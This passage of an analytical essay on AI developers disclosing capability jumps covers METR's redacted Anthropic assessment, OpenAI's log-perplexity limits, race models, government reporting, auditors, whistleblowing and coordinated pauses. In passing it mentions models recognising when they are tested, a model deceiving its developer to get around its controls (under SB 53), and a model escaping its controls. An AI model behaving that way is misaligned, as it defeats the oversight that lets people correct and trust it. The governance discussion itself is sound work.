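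METR is confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, this guess implies that it would be about 1.2 without AI's extra help. METR calls the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

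Employees gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people responded quickly, and because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people and does not yet run important projects alone, though METR saw signs that this could change soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident that it found them all.

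### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and list in general terms what it had seen. According to Bot Mutiny, the list covered key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods instead of more computing power).

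Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and could help its competitors go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This reliance is more serious because the missing evidence did not point clearly to one answer, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another competent group might have reached a different estimate from the same material, so readers lose more by accepting a summary than they would if all the evidence had pointed the same way. For example, an economist who thinks a shortage of chips for experiments will soon slow AI research can't check whether METR's evidence refutes that objection.

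METR disclosed two facts that bear on how far readers should trust it. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence.

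METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before it produced a result. The check could have provided rare direct evidence on premise 3 (rivals sacrifice safety for speed). If Anthropic had doubled its speed while safety's share of its computing power stayed the same, the premise would look weaker, at least for Anthropic. Publishing that share as a single percentage would have helped rivals very little in building better models.

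### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR a private version. The public version stated that AI was making research at Anthropic significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

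METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The omission matters more than the small difference between 1.97 and 2, because a reader of the public report could reasonably think Anthropic was sure the figure was below 2.

The uncertainty mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to warn it when AI is speeding up research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing that Anthropic seemed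 to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The argument for withholding does little to justify this omission. Anthropic could have said that the factor might exceed 2 without revealing any method. Rivals would have learned slightly more about Anthropic's position, but Anthropic let METR publish a central estimate of 2 less than three months later. The omission also kept from the public a warning that the company's own staff had thought worth writing down.

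### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied to METR on the day the assessment appeared. As responsible scaling officer, he oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

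He defended the decision by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers accelerate, and so "would make the risks METR is worried about worse". He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had decided correctly, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, including where it stood against its policy.

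METR's finding about computing power gives this defence some support. If Anthropic had sped up only by buying more chips, rivals could have learned little from the explanation, because they already knew that chips help and were buying as many as they could. An improvement in how researchers work or train models is easier to copy. But if most of the speed-up comes from using very strong internal models, as METR's 80 per cent guess implies, a rival without such models could not copy it quickly. OpenAI is probably the competitor best placed to use the details, and it had already begun using AI in designing its own models.

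McCandlish's reasoning applies better to some of the missing material than to the rest. A description of a training technique is plainly a roadmap for rivals. An analysis of bottlenecks might be one too, since it could show them which problem to solve next. But a government trying to work out whether progress will accelerate again next year would want to read that analysis most. Any summary that fully served the government would also give rivals at least a hint.

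thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have appeared otherwise. That is a reasonable defence of the bargain, because Anthropic was under no obligation to let METR in, and the public now knows more than it did in October. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full version without giving it to competitors.

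### OpenAI's measure of its own models

On 22 November OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", in which Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next, and perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about that next token. A model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains. A model that always predicts the right token with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

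Log-perplexity is the logarithm of this number, so perfect prediction gives 0. To calculate it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms with the sign reversed:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose the model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 0.92. The perplexity is then e<sup>0.92</sup>, or about 2.5, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

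OpenAI measured its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
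| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
| Range not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further large advances, of unknown kind |

Going from 0.76 to the range at the bottom of the table would be a fall of 0.06 to 0.08, about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

OpenAI's graph also shows losses falling much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computers, and in smaller part to automation. METR guessed nearly the reverse for Anthropic, with AI causing most of the acceleration. The two companies may differ, but the measures also differ, since OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, while AECI combines scores on finished tasks and so includes gains from later stages of training. Pachocki also expects AI's share to grow. AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design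 of OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks an avalanche of new ideas for pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

### Why OpenAI published the figures

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Pachocki wrote that publishing them "took some consideration", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed his concern about what competitors would learn. He thus accepted premise 1 (disclosure changes what rivals believe or know) and rejected premise 5 (the harm exceeds the good that others can do with the information).

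The benefit he had in mind was an agreement among developers. They would choose a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit. If the first limit were 0.70, a company at 0.72 could keep improving its base models until they reached 0.70, but would then have to stop until someone had built a monitor that passed an agreed test.

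Pachocki also wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge one another's safety cases. Such an agreement would cover internal models, which a rule about releases would miss.

This kind of agreement needs disclosure, because nobody can tell whether a company has stayed within a limit on a number it doesn't report. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, notes that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it.

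Verification would be especially hard because a limit would give companies a reason to understate their progress, rather than overstate it to impress investors as usual. A company that has promised to stop at a loss of 0.70 and has reached 0.69 could report 0.71 without falsifying anything, for instance by choosing a text that is slightly harder for its model to predict. An evaluator would therefore have to choose the text and run the measurement itself.

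### Doubts about log-perplexity

Scores from different companies are comparable only if the models read the same text and divide it into tokens the same way, as Mint's *Explained* points out. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting the loss per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference.

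Even OpenAI's series may have this problem. In his article on the essay, thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

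A more serious weakness is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although almost three years separate them. In those years OpenAI developed reasoning models, which can do far more than GPT-4 could. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's loss, they could still have made nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss, which is presumably why he also wants other measurements in the agreement.

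A given fall in log-perplexity is also hard to interpret. No model can reach 0, because several continuations of a text are often equally sensible, and nobody knows how low the score can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but about a sixth if it were 0.30. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph. Developers choosing a limit would have the same difficulty, and could set it just beyond the level at which a dangerous ability appears.

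These doubts count more against using log-perplexity as a limit than against publishing it. A government that sees losses fall steeply after a long flat period learns that something has changed, even if it can't predict which abilities will follow.

### Microsoft and Anthropic respond

Microsoft soon followed with a score of 0.819 for its model, MAI-2 Base. The figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies' models use the same tokeniser, which OpenAI developed. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the text a special case and said the company was committed to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test.

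Others called on Anthropic to do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" thezvi asked every leading laboratory to publish its scores, and argued that they needn't be comparable between companies at first, since each company's own trend would be useful. Nathan Calvin, another commenter, suspected that METR's full report contained Anthropic's equivalent figures, though he had no private information. He argued that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them.

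That argument is weak, because OpenAI may have accepted a disadvantage, as thezvi believes it did. The same number may also be more useful to one company's rivals than to another's. For instance, if Anthropic's losses had fallen unusually fast in one month, rivals might guess when it had found a new method and ask what its researchers were working on at the time.

Anthropic may also have had a legal reason for caution. It had just sold shares to the public for the first time, and thezvi wrote that its "quiet period", when a company limits what it tells investors, lasted until 14 December. He also thought shareholders might sue over the figure, asking why Anthropic had not included it in the document it filed before the sale. This was his own reading of securities law, and he did not know how serious the risk was. He noted that Anthropic told investors in the same filing that its call to "pace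 the frontier" did not describe its own plans for developing or releasing models.

Despite any legal risk, Anthropic published its loss curves for Claude, as IT之家 reported, ten days before the quiet period was due to end. If Calvin was right about METR's full report, Anthropic published some of the same kind of information it had removed less than a month earlier. It may have changed its mind about the risk, or decided that OpenAI's disclosure had reduced the downside of its own.

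### How far the two decisions conflict

The two companies published more similar information than their reputations for openness and secrecy that month would suggest.

| Kind of information | METR's public report on Anthropic | OpenAI's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A developer can roughly double its pace without faster growth in training compute | Better pretraining can produce a model that solves open problems in mathematics |
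| Method | Anthropic removed most of it | Almost none |
| Position | An estimated speed-up of 1.9, including results from unreleased models | Losses for successive base models, including an unreleased one |

Both companies revealed that their internal models were ahead of their public ones and roughly how fast they were improving, but not how to build their best models. Anyone who thinks companies should withhold such information would have to criticise Anthropic for allowing METR's estimates as well as OpenAI for publishing its graph.

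OpenAI and Anthropic did disagree about intermediate measures, which are numbers more specific than an overall score but less specific than a description of a technique. OpenAI treated its loss figures as information about its position in the race. Anthropic seems to have treated many comparable numbers as part of its method, which is reasonable in some cases. Suppose one of the missing tables showed that 70 per cent of recent gains came from reinforcement learning, 20 per cent from pretraining and 10 per cent from better data. A rival could use that table to decide where to put its best researchers, even though it would describe no technique.

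OpenAI's graph also contains a hint of this sort. The company's base models improved little for nearly three years, until pretraining began to produce larger gains again with GPT-5.3. A rival that had shifted money from pretraining to reinforcement learning might conclude that it should shift some back. That hint may be more useful to a competitor than the exact value for OpenAI's latest model.

Outsiders can't fully check either claim. METR was independent but could not show much of its evidence. OpenAI showed its numbers, but it had measured them itself, on private code that few others can obtain. METR's estimate is less exposed to a company's wish to look good or harmless, while OpenAI's figures are easier to dispute in detail, as the argument about tokenisers showed.

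The companies' choices are compatible if one judges each piece of information separately. OpenAI could not propose a common limit on log-perplexity while hiding its own. The only comparable purpose McCandlish's critics have identified for publishing Anthropic's account of what drives its speed-up is to let people check METR's work, and a second evaluator could do much of that privately. The understated risk report and the abandoned check on computing power are harder to defend, because an accurate report and a completed check would have given rivals little help.

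### Whether rivals changed course

Both documents changed what some people believed. thezvi reports that many readers of METR's assessment came to expect powerful AI sooner, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

Rival developers probably learned less. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, with its model Opus 5.5, and then the figure of 1.7, so METR's 1.9 was a small increase. The news that AI speeds up AI research also confirmed what a well-equipped rival could see in its own work, as OpenAI was doing.

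Disclosure led to more disclosure, which was the only visible change in conduct. Microsoft published its score in direct response to OpenAI's, and Anthropic's loss curves followed within two weeks. This resembles the imitation in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, except that the companies copied openness instead of recklessness. But publishing a number is easy, and neither Microsoft's statement nor Altman's public support for common limits committed a company to stop at a particular score.

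There is no public evidence that either document made a rival speed up or spend less on safety. This only weakly supports disclosure, because a company that decided in November to spend more would need months to hire staff, obtain computers and train a better model. By early December, outsiders might not have been able to see even a strong reaction.

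## Telling some people and not others

A developer with evidence of a capability jump can tell a government, an evaluator or a rival something that it keeps from everyone else. Anthropic did this when it let METR read data that it later cut from the public report. If a confidential report has a 5 per cent chance of leaking to rivals, its expected effect on the race is a twentieth of that of publishing the same facts. The recipient could still do much of the good that publication would do. The case for withholding information from some recipients is therefore weaker than the case for withholding it from the public.

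| Route | Who learns what | Who can check it | How it may leak | Premise it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to government | Officials learn about capabilities, risks and training plans | Government evaluators, if they can test the model | Careless officials, or theft from a poorly protected office | 1: rivals learn nothing unless the report leaks |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator sees the model or internal data, and the public may get a summary | The evaluator | Weak security, or a summary with too much detail | 5: outsiders can do good without the public learning the method |
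| Protected channel for employees | Internal investigators or a regulator learn what managers have not passed on | Anyone with the power to demand records | A frustrated employee turns to the press | 5: the people who benefit from secrecy no longer control it |
| Notice to other developers, with an agreed pause | Rivals learn that a model has failed a safety test | A shared auditor | Any participant, or the visible pause itself | 2 and 3: rivals have agreed not to speed up |

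### Confidential reports to government

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give each recipient the information it needs. Governments would get the most, including the design, computing power, data and training methods of current and planned models. Other developers and independent experts would get only information about risks, harms and safeguards, such as test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. A developer would receive this information only if it also shared its own, which would stop companies from learning about others' problems while hiding theirs.

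This division keeps most method information away from rivals, but it gives them existence information. A competitor might learn, for example, that someone's model can plan over long periods or discover new ways to attack computers. Existence information seems to have sped up DeepMind's work after GPT-3. A developer worried about the race could therefore report a dangerous jump to the government first, and tell other developers only when they need the information to protect their own models. Some information will be hard to classify. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for aligning a model can be both a safeguard and a capability.

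Kolt and colleagues look for four qualities in a government office that would receive reports: good information security, enough expertise to understand a report, the legal power to respond, and independence. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. That would also limit how much a single leak could reveal.

California and the European Union already require some reports. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office of another reasonable schedule, and are exempt from public records requests.

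SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers certain cases of actual harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A capability jump does not qualify, so the laboratory would not have to report the researcher's mathematics score under this rule. The state would learn of the score only if her laboratory assessed what it meant for catastrophic risk and included that assessment in its next summary, which could be three months away.

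The EU's AI Act mainly uses computing power to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose one if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers must also evaluate these models and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers for breaking them from August 2026. But a capability jump from a better training method crosses no new threshold. Most of the duties also concern models on the EU market, so it is less clear what a developer must report about a model that only its own staff use.

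Under both laws, officials would learn that a powerful model exists, or that something has gone wrong with it. Neither law clearly requires a developer to report promptly that an internal model has become much more capable than expected, so for now such reports are largely voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An official who receives a written summary has to trust the company that wrote it. An evaluator with access to the model can test the company's claims, and one who works inside the laboratory can also notice what the company did not think to report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and suggests that an international authority could place auditors in AI companies in the same way.

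Giving outside evaluators access also creates risks. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), note that an auditor probably has fewer resources for security than a leading laboratory, and so gives thieves another target. Testing can be hazardous too, because an evaluator may have to draw out the dangerous behaviour it is testing for. The model tested may also differ from the one deployed, as it did when outside evaluators examined GPT-4 before its release. One remedy is to compute a hash of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and have the company that supplies the computers confirm that the deployed model's hash matches.

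An evaluator who can see everything may still be unable to say much in public, as METR found. Companies and evaluators could agree in advance on a few questions that the evaluator may always answer publicly, such as whether the model has crossed a named danger threshold and whether the company's public statement omits anything that would change a reader's conclusion. The answers would reveal something about the company's position but nothing about its methods.

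Software could do part of this work with even less exposure. Scher describes an AI system that reads a company's code and research documents and reports to human inspectors only whether it has found a violation, so the inspectors would never see most of the company's secrets. Someone would still have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that the AI system was competent and hard to trick.

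Even a thorough test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Scher notes that evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An evaluator can confirm that the researcher's model solves the problems, but finding no dangerous capabilities would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Channels for employees

Reports and evaluations depend on the company's cooperation. If managers decide not to test a model, or leave a result out of a summary, only the staff may know. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest programmes that would let employees tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator that their company had skipped its tests.

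A good channel also reduces the unilateralist's curse. If one of ten colleagues wrongly concludes that the laboratory is hiding a disaster and calls a reporter, her mistake becomes public. If she goes instead to investigators who can read the logs, they only lose some time checking her claim. The two dozen or more people who spoke to Axios in November may have had no official channel they trusted, although this isn't clear from the article.

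SB 53 bars developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern.

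But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests mathematical ability may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, but a surprising test score isn't illegal. The EU's whistleblower directive likewise covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. So the people most likely to notice a capability jump first may have the least protection when they report it.

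Scher would go further and pay informants. Under an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, and they have earned more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would suit reports of a secret project that breaks a clear rule better than reports of an ambiguous test result, because someone who stands to gain from raising an alarm has a reason to exaggerate.

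### When it helps to let rivals see

Telling rivals can help if each developer is willing to slow down when it can see the others doing so, even though it looks like the worst option for anyone who fears a race. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would make such a pause hold.

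Unlike the race models of 2013 and 2023, their model lets each firm respond to what the other does. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and disappears once both have stopped. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

At some level of technology, the danger becomes great enough that a firm would want to stop if its rival also stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past this level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, so it doesn't fear being left behind.

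Now suppose the news takes time to arrive. A firm that stops falls behind during the delay, while its rival's work continues to endanger both firms. If the average delay is too long, one possible equilibrium is that both firms race until a disaster occurs. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop. They overshoot the safe stopping point, but the overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

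The delay can sometimes be long. In one of the paper's examples, if its units of time are years, a continued race leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping first is still worthwhile when the rival takes an average of almost 15 years to notice, even though the chance that the rival notices before disaster is then only about 6 per cent. This is because a future in which both firms have stopped is worth 8.5 times as much to a firm as a race to the end.

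That example assumes each firm is certain that its rival is rational. The paper then adds the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose the numbers are the same, but each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both firms stopping immediately is one possible equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and cooperation is possible again.

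Faster news does harm in the middle range because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both firms keep racing while they wait for proof, neither stops. Where trust is very low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, while a large one would help.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper on whether companies that care only about profit could slow down in this way without government intervention.

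Firms in this model can speed up, slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Two firms are pacing if both advance at speed g.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ the yearly risk of disaster while capability is ahead of safety. If this risk is constant, the results are:

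- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain pacing;
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing regardless of what happens is not.

In the middle range both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

The paper then supposes that a firm's progress stays hidden for a time, L, until it deploys its new model. A firm that secretly races during this time gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing can last only if this lead is not worth the danger of the race that follows. With constant risk and a discount rate of r, the condition is

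(e<sup>kL</sup> − 1)/k + e<sup>kL</sup>/(r − α + β + λ) ≤ 1/(r − g(α − β)),

where k = α − βg − r − λ. The left side is the value of cheating, first before the rival finds out and then afterwards. The right side is the value of continuing to pace.

Suppose profit depends almost entirely on being ahead (α = 1 and β = 0.95), safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the discount rate is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 5 per cent. Pacing is then worth 13.3. Cheating is worth only 10 if the rival notices at once, but its value grows with the delay before the rival notices and reaches 13.3 at about seven and a half months. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent, firms would still have reason to keep pacing with a delay of up to 19 months, because a race would be worse for the cheat as well.

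These numbers are invented, but the length of the delay matters in practice. Kokotajlo guessed that developers already waited three to nine months before announcing new capabilities. In the first example, pacing would survive a three-month delay but not a nine-month one. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an embedded evaluator who reported on each company's unreleased models could be enough to preserve pacing.

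In this model, observing each other's progress makes it possible for firms to hold back but doesn't guarantee that they will. When firms learn of a rival's hidden progress only after a delay, racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so firms still need some reason to expect restraint from each other. The model also assumes that a new AI system brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. A laboratory that uses a system internally to speed up its own research gains from it immediately, which would make cheating more tempting.

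Both papers deal only with information about a developer's position in the race. They support showing competitors that position, particularly when everyone wants to slow down, but not how the developer reached it.

### An agreement to pause

Alaga and Schuett describe how developers could connect disclosure to a response. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A developer or an outside auditor tests a leading model for dangerous capabilities.
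2. If the model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

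The other developers learn that a dangerous capability exists, but they have agreed to stop instead of pursuing it, and the publication ban keeps the method from them. If everyone honors the agreement, premise 2 (rivals respond by speeding up) fails.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually require the scheme, but they consider a shared auditor the most promising option until then. The auditor would test every participant's models by the same standard and could tell the other developers about a failure without passing on commercial details.

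A shared auditor might also help companies comply with competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement among rivals to stop developing a product could break either law, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies each commit independently to pausing, communicate through a third party, and avoid retaliating against companies that don't join. They also mention that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance.

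Cheating and free-riding are harder to prevent. A company that would earn $3 billion by continuing might accept a $1 billion penalty. Penalties tied to revenue could make that unprofitable, but they would not bind a company that never signed. Such a company could catch up while the others waited, and it might learn of the pause even without a notice. If several laboratories suddenly delayed similar models, outsiders could guess why, as Flyorov did when American physicists stopped publishing.

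A participating company might also falsely claim that a pause is needed, either to protect its lead or to catch up. Transparent tests and protections for whistleblowers would make false claims riskier for the company. Even an honest pause could lead to another capability jump if developers spent it improving their methods on small models, then applied all the improvements at once when large training runs resumed.

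The scheme does not define its most important terms, including how dangerous a capability must be and which models count as similar. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That shows wide support for the principle, but the hardest decision, how dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous, remains open. A high score in mathematics would not by itself trigger a pause, but it would be a good reason to run tests that might trigger one.

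### Why hidden research is hard to find

Any agreement to slow down depends on noticing when somebody breaks it. Scher's paper explains why governments that have agreed to ban some AI research could find a breach hard to detect. About half of the new methods that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Most people own less than that, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

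Larger experiments are easier to detect. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a laboratory that wants to advance the frontier eventually has to use many chips. At that stage, inspectors who monitor large data centres could check whether a training run uses a method new to them. This would catch a developer that invented a method in secret and then used it on monitored computers, but not one with a large secret data centre.

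For now, the people working on a secret project can also expose it. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to frontier AI. Their movements and conversations can reveal a project, and some may report it out of conscience, which is why Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best way to find covert projects. If AI systems take over the research, a project will need far fewer people, and inspectors will lose much of this evidence.

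When research is hard to observe, a company that fears a secret rival has less reason to slow down, as in the models where news arrives late. But the company can also keep its own method secret more easily, which supports premise 4 (withholding keeps the information from rivals for long enough to matter). Developers could agree on monitoring while their research still needs many people and large computers, which are easier to observe than whatever may replace them.

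### What the researcher should do

The researcher whose model solved most of a set of previously unsolved problems should first try to prove herself wrong. She can grade the answers by hand, search the training data for the problems, and ask a colleague to write 20 new ones of similar difficulty. If earlier models solve about 5 per cent of such problems and hers solves 12 of the 20, the chance of a model no better than its predecessors doing that well is less than one in a billion. Leaked problems could not explain the result because the problems are new, and grading by hand would rule out a faulty script.

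She should record every test as she runs it, including the problems the model failed, so that she doesn't remember only the results that supported her first impression.

She should tell the people responsible for the model's safety and security before the checks are finished, and she can say that the score is unconfirmed. If the result is real, a thief would gain much more from the weights than the laboratory had assumed, and restricting access for a few weeks would cause little disruption. She still has good reason to keep an unchecked score from rivals and the public.

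Once the result holds up, the laboratory should let an outside evaluator test the model and should inform a government body that can act on the findings. She can press for both and ask for an answer by a set date. Officials need to know what the model can do, whether the laboratory can control it, and whether the laboratory plans to use it to develop the next one. They may need some training details, but she should leave out the change that produced the jump unless they cannot judge the risk without it. A later public statement could omit all training details.

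If her laboratory refuses, she would have to consider the internal channel for concerns and, if that fails, a regulator. She should get independent legal advice before going outside the company, since her protection depends on her job, where she works and whom she tells. A regulator is a better first choice than a reporter because it can demand the evidence and is less likely to reveal the result to competitors.

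How long she can justify withholding the result depends on who she is withholding it from. She has no good reason to keep it from the laboratory's safety staff for more than a day or so. She can reasonably wait to tell government evaluators while she checks an ordinary score, but not after she has confirmed a large jump and the laboratory has started using the model to automate its research. If the model shows signs of escaping its controls, she should tell the evaluators before she has finished checking.

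The case for telling the public is strongest when people outside the laboratory face a serious danger and those with the power to act have had a fair chance to do so and done nothing. It is also strong if the laboratory publicly denies what she has confirmed. Because of the unilateralist's curse, she should hold herself to a higher standard before doing this alone. She should also decide in advance how long to give them, perhaps eight weeks if the model stays under control and much less if it doesn't. Otherwise she may find a new reason to wait each week while the laboratory uses the model to build its successor.
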